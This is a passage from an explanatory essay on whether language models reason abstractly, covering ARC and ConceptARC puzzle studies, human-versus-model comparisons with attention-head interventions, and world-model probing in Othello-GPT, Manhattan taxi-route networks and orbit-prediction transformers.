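In another translation task, all the models did better than random strings, but that is a low bar. The right answer includes the name "Mary" and several word roots that also appear in the prompt, so a model that merely copied pieces of the prompt would beat a random string too. The task has a better safeguard against copying, because the endings change their meaning between two invented languages. The ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so copying it gives the wrong tense. The digit language rules out copying altogether, but only one set-up did well on it.

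Another possible explanation is the models' training. Web text contains many codes, ciphers and invented languages, and most of these models were also trained to follow instructions. They could have learned a general routine of finding a word's definition in the prompt and writing down the matching symbol. Much of the digit translation would then be a chain of look-ups, with no representation of the sentence as a whole.

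However, a routine that works for any word and any symbol is fairly abstract. The prompt also doesn't list "her", so to write 354 the model has to treat it as a pronoun that is both female and possessive, and combine three rules. The successes therefore count strongly against the recall account and against a parrot that has learned only which words go together. They count less against a richer version of the local-rules account, in which a model applies one small rule after another. A stricter test would swap two definitions, such as those of 4 and 5, and check that all the affected digits change and no others do. An intervention on the activations would be better still, since Zimmerman and colleagues looked only at outputs.

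### How people answer everyday questions

Critics who treat sensitivity to surface details as proof that LLMs don't reason usually assume that people are different. Studdiford and Lupyan tested that assumption in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026). They wrote 433 short questions about everyday situations, each with two possible answers. The questions covered how objects move and change, and where things are in relation to a person. For example, after "Chicago is North of Ali. Ali turns around", the choice is between Chicago being north or south of Ali. The correct answer is north, because turning around doesn't change Ali's location. Some questions left out the outcome, and others gave the outcome but left out part of what led to it.

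The 142 people in the analysis were right only 71 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Their answers were also inconsistent in ways that would not be expected if they were reasoning from an abstract representation of the situation. They did better on compass questions about distant things such as cities (64 per cent) than about nearby things such as paintings (58 per cent), though the geometry is identical. When asked what happens to coffee on the table if Ali turns on the stove, 79 per cent correctly said it gets colder. When the question replaced coffee with stew, fewer than 1 per cent said the stew gets colder.

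The stew result calls for the same caution as the small kiwis, because someone who reads about a stew and a stove may reasonably assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. That excuse doesn't apply to the painting to the north or the empty teapot. People were twice as likely to blame an empty teapot as an empty jar for wetting the table when it fell over.

Inattention doesn't explain the errors well. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and, later in the session, repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People tended to make the same mistakes again and even wrote justifications for them.

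The researchers then gave the questions to 46 LLMs. Many had trouble with the same questions as people. Gemma-4-12B matched people best, with a correlation of 0.89 between its accuracy and theirs across question types. It was right 61 per cent of the time, somewhat less often than people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 did much better than people, answering 90 and 87 per cent of questions correctly, and resembled them less because they avoided many human mistakes. Even so, R1 tended to write longer chains of thought for questions that people found harder.

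### Two kinds of attention head

Similar errors can have different causes, so Studdiford and Lupyan looked inside the open models. Each layer's attention operation consists of several parallel units called heads. For each question, the researchers wrote three versions that changed the relation, and therefore the answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south". They wrote three more that changed only the content, for example by replacing "painting" with "mountain", which left the answer the same.

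They then ran the original question and replaced one head's activations with those from an altered version. Let $D$ be the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, measured as the difference between their scores just before the model turns them into probabilities. The effect of the swap is

$$\Delta = D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{after the swap}}.$$

A head is abstraction-sensitive if swaps from the "south" version have a larger effect than swaps from the "mountain" version, and content-sensitive if the reverse is true. The models contained both kinds, and the content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers.

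The researchers then tested which heads make the models answer as people do. When they switched off the most content-sensitive heads by setting their output to zero, the match with human answers soon deteriorated. Switching off the most abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the match less than switching off heads at random. This pattern held across the 15 models they tested this way. The activations of content-sensitive heads also better predicted which questions people would get right. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that LLMs answer in human-like ways because they match patterns, and that people probably rely heavily on pattern-matching too.

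Part of this result follows from the study's design, because people's accuracy varies between the painting and the mountain, and a head that ignores that difference can't help explain the variation. A further result avoids this problem. Switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' preference for *correct* answers more than switching off abstraction-sensitive ones did, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The models seem to use content to get answers right as well as to make human mistakes.

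The inference from models to people is weaker. The researchers swapped activations in models but did no equivalent test on the participants' brains, and LLMs learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human errors without sharing the process that causes them. The study also doesn't show how the most accurate models work, because the researchers had no access to their activations. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models also match patterns, but have learned to choose abstractions that suit the task.

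### From "sensitive to content" to "not reasoning"

According to the usual argument against LLMs, a system that reasons from an abstract rule gives the same answer whenever the rule applies. LLMs change their answers when irrelevant details change, so they don't reason from abstract rules. If that argument is sound, people don't reason from abstract rules either, at least on problems about paintings and teapots.

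The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion. When an irrelevant detail changes an answer, something besides the rule influenced that answer, but the system may still have the rule and use it at other times. People who think the painting has moved to the south can usually see their mistake when they stop to think. The models that made such mistakes also had attention heads that responded to the relation rather than the content. A single failure is therefore poor evidence about what a system can represent, though frequent failures are still good evidence about what it usually does.

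The findings are also relevant to Goertzel's premise that people can hardly describe an abstract representation without forming one. Studdiford and Lupyan cite earlier experiments by Lupyan in which people could correctly state the rule for odd and even numbers, yet often took 798 for an odd number. Many of those who answered correctly still judged it "less even" than 400. These people surely had the rule, so the results are consistent with the premise. But being able to describe the rule didn't guarantee that they would apply it. Goertzel found a similar gap in ChatGPT, though people perhaps show it less often and with less bizarre results.

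This supports the evidential claim but makes it less specific to LLMs. The evidence on the factual claim is mixed. The irrelevant numbers and the content-sensitive heads fit the local-rules account, while the digit language and the abstraction-sensitive heads favour the abstraction account, and a single model can evidently contain both kinds of mechanism. The recall account fits all of these results poorly. The improvement from 2024 models to GPT-5.4 counts against the architectural claim, but only for problems whose surface has changed.

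## Grid puzzles: right answers from unintended rules

When o1-preview took 10 per cent off every price of Liam's school supplies, its wrong total showed that its rule was faulty. A faulty rule can also happen to produce the right answer, in which case the score doesn't reveal the fault. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by giving models grid puzzles and asking them to state the rule behind each answer.

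The puzzles follow the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

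Chollet thought that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence if a developer can produce that skill with training data. A program trained on millions of chess games may be excellent at chess and useless at a new game. He therefore gave each puzzle its own rule and only a few examples. The puzzles draw on basic knowledge that he expected any person to have, such as what counts as an object, which group is larger, and what lies inside what.

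### One puzzle, two rules

Testers usually give models the grids as text, with an arbitrary number for each colour. Blue is 1, red 2, green 3, yellow 4, grey 5, magenta 6, orange 7 and cyan 8. In this invented puzzle, each grid is a row of three cells and the answer is a single cell.

| | What a person sees | What a model reads | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue, green, cyan | 1 3 8 | green (3) |
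| Example 2 | magenta, yellow, red | 6 4 2 | yellow (4) |
| New row | orange, blue, grey | 7 1 5 | ? |

The intended rule is to keep the colour in the middle of the row, which gives blue. But "sort the numbers and keep the middle one" also fits both examples, and it gives grey. A person looking at colours would be unlikely to think of the second rule, because colours have no numerical order. If the new row had been orange, grey, blue, both rules would have given grey, and the answer wouldn't have shown which one the solver had used.

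### Scores from 2024 to 2026

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs competitions on these puzzles, has released two harder versions of the original test, which is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the same format. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra did much better at these games once it could keep its reasoning between requests.

The table's 2024 scores come from Beger and colleagues, and its 2025 scores come from ARC Prize. The spring 2026 scores come from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. For November 2026, the standard ARC-AGI-3 score comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the rest come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

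| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry | 2024 | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 (preview), high effort | December 2024 | 88% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best contest entry | 2025 | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 95.8% |
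| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard set-up | November 2026 | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, keeping its reasoning state | November 2026 | 100% |

People averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier, public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. On the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the start-up Poetiq reached 75 per cent in December 2025, a score that The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* described as far above human level. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, but Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra also wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as compact logical rules in its own shorthand. A player who understands a game poorly would normally waste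 moves, so this efficiency is better evidence of a usable model of the game than the score alone.

Chollet's worry about training data still applies. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The best commercial LLM had a similar score a year earlier, though on a different selection of puzzles. A network so small can't have much general knowledge, so at least some of the skill presumably comes from practice with this kind of grid.

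The best contest entry of 2026 solved 91.25 per cent of the puzzles in the hidden part of the ARC-AGI-2 test, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Because those puzzles were hidden, stored answers can't explain the score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another high-scoring entry, which solved 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an LLM each write programs to transform the grids and test them, and a further component inspects and revises the results. Testing a program against the examples eliminates rules that don't fit them, but both rules in the puzzle above would pass.

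### Asking models for their rules

Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles that Mitchell and two co-workers built in 2023. It has 30 puzzles of varying abstractness for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The puzzles are easier for people than ARC's, and the concept behind each one is clearer.

The team gave the puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, once as numbers and once as images. They tested the models with and without the ability to write and run Python code, and tried o3 at low and medium reasoning effort. Models had one attempt per puzzle and had to return a rule in words and a finished grid. The researchers compared the results with unpublished data from the 2023 study, in which people saw the puzzles as images, filled in the grids with an editing tool and wrote down their rules.

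A member of the team graded each rule and a second member checked the grade. An *intended* rule captures the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An *unintended* rule fits all the examples but uses something else, and a *wrong* rule doesn't fit the examples. When four graders separately judged 192 of the rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects this for agreement by luck:

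$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

It averaged 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

The next table gives the results with medium reasoning and Python. The last three columns divide only the correct answers. The human row leaves out the 19 per cent of people's rules that the team couldn't classify.

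| Solver | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
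| People, images | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

In one puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of the row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often, sort them and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. In another, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid.

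### Why accuracy misleads in both directions

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 solved slightly more of them than people did, but more than a quarter of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. These rules also worked less well on new grids. By the team's figures, o3 stated an intended rule for about 275 of the 480 puzzles and got about 96 per cent of those right. It stated an unintended rule for about 137 and got 55 per cent of those right, although all of these rules fitted the examples. Gemini's figures are almost the same. A score that counts all correct answers equally, whatever the stated rule, will overstate how well the model would do on further puzzles about the same idea.

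Accuracy can also rank models misleadingly. The team ran 48 of the text puzzles three times, without Python. Over these runs, o3 solved 74 per cent and Claude 61 per cent, but they stated the intended rule about equally often (60 and 59 per cent). Claude also failed some puzzles only because of formatting. Counting correct grids in the wrong format, for example with extra brackets around the rows, raises its score on the full set without Python from 60.2 to 72.5 per cent.

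With images, accuracy understates how often the models found the intended rule. o3 solved only 29.2 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent, and Gemini solved 5.8 per cent but stated the intended rule for 23.5 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. The team found at least one such visual error in about half of o3's answers and three-quarters of Gemini's. When the puzzles changed from text to images, o3's accuracy fell by 46 percentage points, but the share of puzzles for which it stated the intended rule fell by only about 17, so most of the drop in accuracy came from trouble seeing and drawing the grids.

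The shortcuts are probably much rarer in the best current models, although Beger and colleagues haven't graded any of those. If newer models' unintended rules fail on nearly half of new grids, as o3's did, a model that solves 98.5 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 could be relying on them in only a few per cent of the puzzles. But a model with a great deal of practice on such grids may have found shortcuts that fail less often.

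GPT-5.2 shows some evidence of that kind of practice. In a preliminary experiment, the team replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, such as "&" for 2 and "@" for 3. This leaves the structure of every puzzle unchanged, just as new names do in a word problem. Over two runs with each set of characters, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77 and 81 per cent to 63 and 67 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and from about 23 per cent to between 13 and 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers conclude that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model too closely to the digits. Part of the drop may instead occur because software may split a row of punctuation marks into tokens less evenly than a row of digits. Either way, GPT-5.2's accuracy depended partly on the choice of symbols, which should not matter.

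### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

This evidence relies on the models' own descriptions, and a model could produce a grid in one way and describe it in another. The team therefore checked whether each rule at least matched its grid. For text puzzles, the rule matched in 98 per cent of o3's answers, 94 per cent of Gemini's and 92 per cent of Claude's. The matches on wrong answers are the most informative, because a grid can be wrong in so many ways that an odd rule is unlikely to match the model's exact wrong grid by coincidence.

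A match still doesn't prove that the model found its answer by that rule. The required format put the rule before the grid, so the model may have followed the rule it had just written, regardless of what happened in its chain of thought. It would help to edit the stated rule before the model writes the grid and see whether the grid changes to fit.

The grades also describe single attempts. When each model tried the same puzzle three times, its rules all fell into the same category only a little more than half the time. o3 stated the intended rule in at least one of its four text set-ups for 86 per cent of the puzzles, so it evidently could find most of the intended rules but didn't reliably choose them over the alternatives.

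The human data are also incomplete. Nobody recorded rules for people's wrong answers, and some participants described the editing tool instead of the puzzle ("Press the Copy button"). If every unclassifiable rule were in fact an unintended one, people would have used the intended rule in only 74 per cent of their correct answers, about as often as o3. That is very unlikely, but the true difference between people and o3 could well be smaller than in the table. Nobody has given people the puzzles as numbers either, and if someone did, some people might start sorting the numbers too.

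Graders also had to decide which rules were intended, and an unintended rule isn't necessarily shallow. In an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini recoloured magenta cells that touched a black region reaching the edge of the grid. The team classes this as a substitute for the idea of containment, but a mathematician would define "outside" in much the same way, as whatever connects to the edge. Claude's rule for finding the bottom shape in a stack was much worse. It picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which works only if the shapes on top hide enough of the bottom one. Beger and colleagues describe unintended rules as a mismatch with how people see the puzzles, not as errors. The share of unintended rules is therefore an upper limit on the share of superficial ones, if the graders recognised all the intended rules.

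### Mitchell's proposals for testing machines

Psychologists distinguish *performance*, what someone does on a test, from *competence*, the ability the test is meant to measure. Mitchell, a co-author of the ConceptARC study, made this distinction one of six principles in her 2025 NeurIPS lecture, which she summarised in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She proposes that AI researchers borrow methods from people who study babies and animals, because neither babies nor animals can just take a test designed for adults.

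Her example of competence without performance is babies. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants under about nine months don't know that a hidden toy still exists, because they don't search for it. Later researchers argued that they do know, but forget to search or can't yet coordinate the movements. ARC-AGI-3 is a close parallel. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 did far better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with these settings.

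Mitchell puts most weight on control experiments that test other explanations for a success. In 1904 a German commission declared that a horse called Clever Hans could really do arithmetic, since he could answer even without his trainer. Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans answered by tapping his hoof, and he was reading people's expressions to know when to stop.

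A more recent dispute took longer to resolve. In a 2007 study, babies who had watched a puppet struggle up a hill preferred a puppet that helped it over one that pushed it down. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and found that babies preferred whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The first group objected to details of the new scenes. In 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI researchers rarely retest and dispute each other's findings like this, partly because conferences dismiss such work as lacking novelty.

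Her remaining advice to researchers is to watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, vary the test items, investigate the mechanism behind a score, study failures, and publish negative results. The ConceptARC study follows most of this advice, though a stated rule is, in her words, only a "first approximation" to the mechanism.

### Abstraction as compression

Hector Zenil of King's College London objects to ARC for a different reason. He told Nautilus that it asks a system to behave like a human, which isn't necessarily a sign of intelligence. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he discusses an alternative that he and his colleagues published in *Nature Communications*. The alternative treats abstraction as compression. A system finds a short description from which it can recover the data, then uses that description to predict what comes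 next.

The standard measure of this in the mathematical theory of randomness is the complexity $K(s)$ of a sequence $s$, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits that repeat 01 have a very low complexity, because "print 01 half a million times" is enough to produce them. For a typical random sequence, no program is much shorter than the sequence itself, and even a perfect predictor could do no better than guess. An ideal system would therefore find every regularity and predict whatever can be predicted. Zenil calls such a system superintelligent, which is a far higher standard than matching human ability.

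Zenil's team asked leading LLMs to form abstract models from data, work out what had produced a given result, and predict and generate short sequences. The LLMs did poorly as the problems became more complex, even when the type of problem stayed the same. Some newer versions did worse than their predecessors, which Zenil attributes to developers optimising for human-centred tests. He infers that LLMs combine things they have seen and fail when those are not enough.

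This is nearly Goertzel's patchwork, but the inference is hasty because a model may have a usable rule and make more mistakes on harder problems, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Zenil's conclusions are also milder than one would expect from his team's scores. He thinks LLMs compress a model of the world and can do "some very basic abstract reasoning", and says the results moved him towards the view that pattern matching and more data will suffice. He credits recent proofs of old mathematical problems to LLMs' connections with symbolic systems, which doesn't fit OpenAI's account of the unit distance proof.

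Rules can be judged by compression, which favours the shorter rule whether or not a person would have thought of it. In one ConceptARC puzzle, o3 used five steps about repeating rows and columns to express "copy out one of the objects", and the shorter description is clearly better. But "keep the middle cell" and "keep the middle number" are about equally short. The first is right only because people assume the numbers are just labels, so a test that ignores human assumptions can't penalise a model for choosing the second.

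Some correct answers came with odd rules, so even a correct grid doesn't show that the solver had the intended idea. This extends Goertzel's evidential claim from explanations to solutions. The explanations were more informative here than the answers. His factual claim is less well supported, since most of the models' correct answers came with the intended rule, but the inconsistency between runs and the dependence on digits fit his picture of a patchwork. New puzzles on a hidden test count against the recall account. The shortcuts support the local-rules account and the intended rules support the abstraction account, but o3 switched between shortcuts and intended rules on the same puzzles. LLMs' scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up rose from under 1 per cent to 81 per cent in about eight months, which is strong evidence against the architectural claim for tasks of this kind.

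## Othello boards, street maps and planetary orbits: do models build world models?

The rule a model writes down for a grid puzzle is only indirect evidence of how the model solved it. Researchers can get more direct evidence by training a small network on data whose structure they know, then looking for that structure inside the network. They have done this with moves in the board game Othello, taxi routes through Manhattan and the positions of orbiting planets. These networks can't hold a conversation, but like LLMs, they learned by predicting what comes next in a sequence. In each case, the researchers tested whether the network had built a world model of the board, the streets or the solar system.

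### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, such as C5 or E3. The researchers did not give the network a board, the rules or a list of which squares are neighbours. In new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games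 that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time on games outside its training data.

They then trained probes (small classifiers) to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer, little better than the error rate of about 27 per cent on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer of its own was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer.

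The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this more powerful probe might itself have worked out the board from traces of the moves. But an untrained network also passes on traces of the moves, and the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time when applied to one. Training had evidently added something, though perhaps only a more convenient record of the moves.

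Li and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the network's activations. They took an unfinished game and chose one disc to flip, such as a white disc on E6. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for E6 changed to black. They had to repeat this in each later layer, because those layers also use unaltered information about earlier moves and would otherwise restore the white disc. Then they let the network finish its prediction.

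If the altered board had ten legal moves, the researchers compared those with the network's ten most probable moves, counting every legal move it missed and every illegal one it included. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have stored answers for those boards, so this is strong evidence against the recall account.

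### Why "mine or yours" worked

The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. These probes were right 99.6 per cent of the time at the best layer, compared with only 75 per cent for the black-and-white probes.

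A little algebra explains the difference. Let $s$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be 1 when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc is black exactly when $sp = 1$. If the activations encode $s$ and $p$ separately, a linear probe can compute only

$$f(s,p) = as + bp + c.$$

To identify black discs, $f$ would have to be positive at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and negative at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Adding the two positive values gives $2c > 0$, but adding the two negative values gives $2c < 0$, so no linear probe can identify black discs. A probe with a hidden layer can in effect multiply $s$ by $p$, which is why the first study's larger probes succeeded.

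The network probably encodes pieces as "mine" and "yours" because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. If it stored colours, it would need one version of the rule for Black and another for White. Its encoding is more abstract than the one the researchers first looked for because it stays the same when the colours swap.

It also made the intervention much simpler. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a single vector $v$ to the activations $h$ in each layer,

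$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" on that square and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with errors falling from 2.73 to 0.02. This largely answers the worry about powerful probes, because a single direction can't work out a board.

The same probes were already right 90.9 per cent of the time on the earliest activations that Nanda and colleagues tested, which makes the figure of 99.6 per cent less impressive. Much of a board is easy to guess from who played where. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore measured how well one could predict each square from the moves without working out which discs had flipped. After allowing for this baseline, it found that the evidence for a world model is strongest when the probes classify discs as "mine" or "yours".

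### One board from many narrow rules

A network can represent the board accurately without using one general method to compute it. Interpretability researchers who examined Othello-GPT in 2024 concluded that it probably computes the board using many independent rules, each covering a small part of it, although they couldn't rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside them. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, an account of a bachelor's thesis, defines rules of this type, such as one that might apply when exactly two discs in a given direction need flipping before the line reaches a particular square. A network of this kind needs separate rules for different squares, directions and distances, whereas a person would apply the same idea of a trapped line everywhere on the board.

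Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This shortcut may work because most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so the network may not need the whole board to find them. But it still used the board late in the game, because flipping a disc in its internal representation changed its predictions correctly.

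This case doesn't fit neatly on either side of the distinction between local rules and abstraction. The network seems to compute the board using many local rules, but the result is one consistent board, which the network uses to predict moves. Goertzel thought ChatGPT lacked this consistency, though he had already conceded that models could have it in toy domains like this one.

### Directions through an impossible Manhattan

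A map of Manhattan is a larger test, with about 4,600 intersections and 9,800 one-way links between them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned taxi rides into sequences of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

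Nearly every next turn the three networks predicted was legal. The shortest-route network's routes were the shortest possible 97 per cent of the time, even between places that had not been paired in its training data. A probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations more than 90 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model, and illustrate this with a simplified version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, which hold 1,000 each, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full. A test has to look many moves ahead to show that the program isn't tracking the board.

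If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any directions that are legal after one are legal after the other. In their own tests, the researchers gave each network both routes and checked whether it accepted the same continuations after each. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The researchers also checked whether the networks could tell different situations apart, and the random-walk network was almost perfect.

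The researchers then tried to draw the map that would make the random-walk network's routes possible. Their map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers that crossed other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors couldn't explain the impossible streets.

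Detours had a drastic effect. At each turn, there was a 1 per cent chance that the researchers would replace the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The shortest-route network then completed only 66 per cent of its routes, down from 99 per cent. Training routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly

$$0.99^{38} \approx 68\%$$

of routes of that length would meet no detour at all. Almost every route with even one detour must therefore have failed. A driver with a map could simply have gone round the block. The random-walk network was far more robust and still completed 93 per cent of its routes when half the turns were detours.

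The Othello networks also depended on their training data. Li and colleagues had trained a second network on championship games from a set of about 140,000, and their probes could read most of its board too. But Vafa and colleagues found that this network usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and that it broke down as soon as they forced it to play unusual moves. The network trained on random games passed both tests.

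### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the taxi networks and reached a different conclusion about the one that had produced the impossible map, finding evidence that it tracked the taxi's location. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the random-walk network's activations at least 90 per cent of the times it was there. To test whether the network used this information, they changed its activations mid-ride, subtracting the direction for the taxi's actual intersection and adding the direction for another one next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then output the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. It never did so without the change, and did so only 8 per cent of the time when they used random intersections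 instead.

The network also encoded the direction of the destination in part of its activations. When the researchers removed that part, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

They trace most of the illegal turns to the network losing track of the taxi's position, even though its map is accurate. The network represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so the directions for different intersections overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, which hardly ever occurs in training, the signal for the true position becomes weak. The signal for an overlapping intersection can then be stronger, and the network may produce a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. Because these mistakes are not random, the control with random errors couldn't rule them out.

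When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of ordinary rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. With heavy detours, the success rate rose from 63 to only 72 per cent. Errors in tracking position therefore explain much of the network's failure, but apparently not all of it.

Their defence doesn't extend to the network trained on shortest routes. The table combines their measurements with those of Vafa and colleagues.

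| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal (Vafa and colleagues) | about 100% | about 100% |
| Same continuations after routes to the same place (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Routes completed with 10% detours (Vafa and colleagues) | 6% | 100% |
| Intersections readable at least 90% of the time (Beckmann and colleagues) | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection along a street readable (Beckmann and colleagues) | 23.5% | 89.2% |

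Size can't be the main reason for the shortest-route network's poor map, although that network was smaller and had less training data. The network trained on slightly altered shortest routes was as large as the random-walk network, yet only 17.1 per cent of its intersections were readable to the same standard. Shortest routes use only a few of the possible ways across town, so predicting them requires little knowledge of how the other streets connect.

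*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) retrained networks on the taxi data and found that adding layers also improved them substantially, while widening each layer made little difference. It added a second training goal, so that the network predicted its own next internal state as well as the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues compared networks of the same size, the one with this extra goal represented the streets better, scoring 94.8 per cent against 81.9.

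### Orbits without a law of gravity

Predicting planets well doesn't require knowing why they move. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, and only later did Isaac Newton explain the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer trained on orbits would get as far as Newton.

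Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for new solar systems. The researchers then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) to output the force on each planet. They gave it the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly.

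In a larger version of the test, they used software that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, so distance had no effect on gravity. As a check, they applied a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well, and the same software recovered Newton's law from its predictions.

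### What a network assumes on a new task

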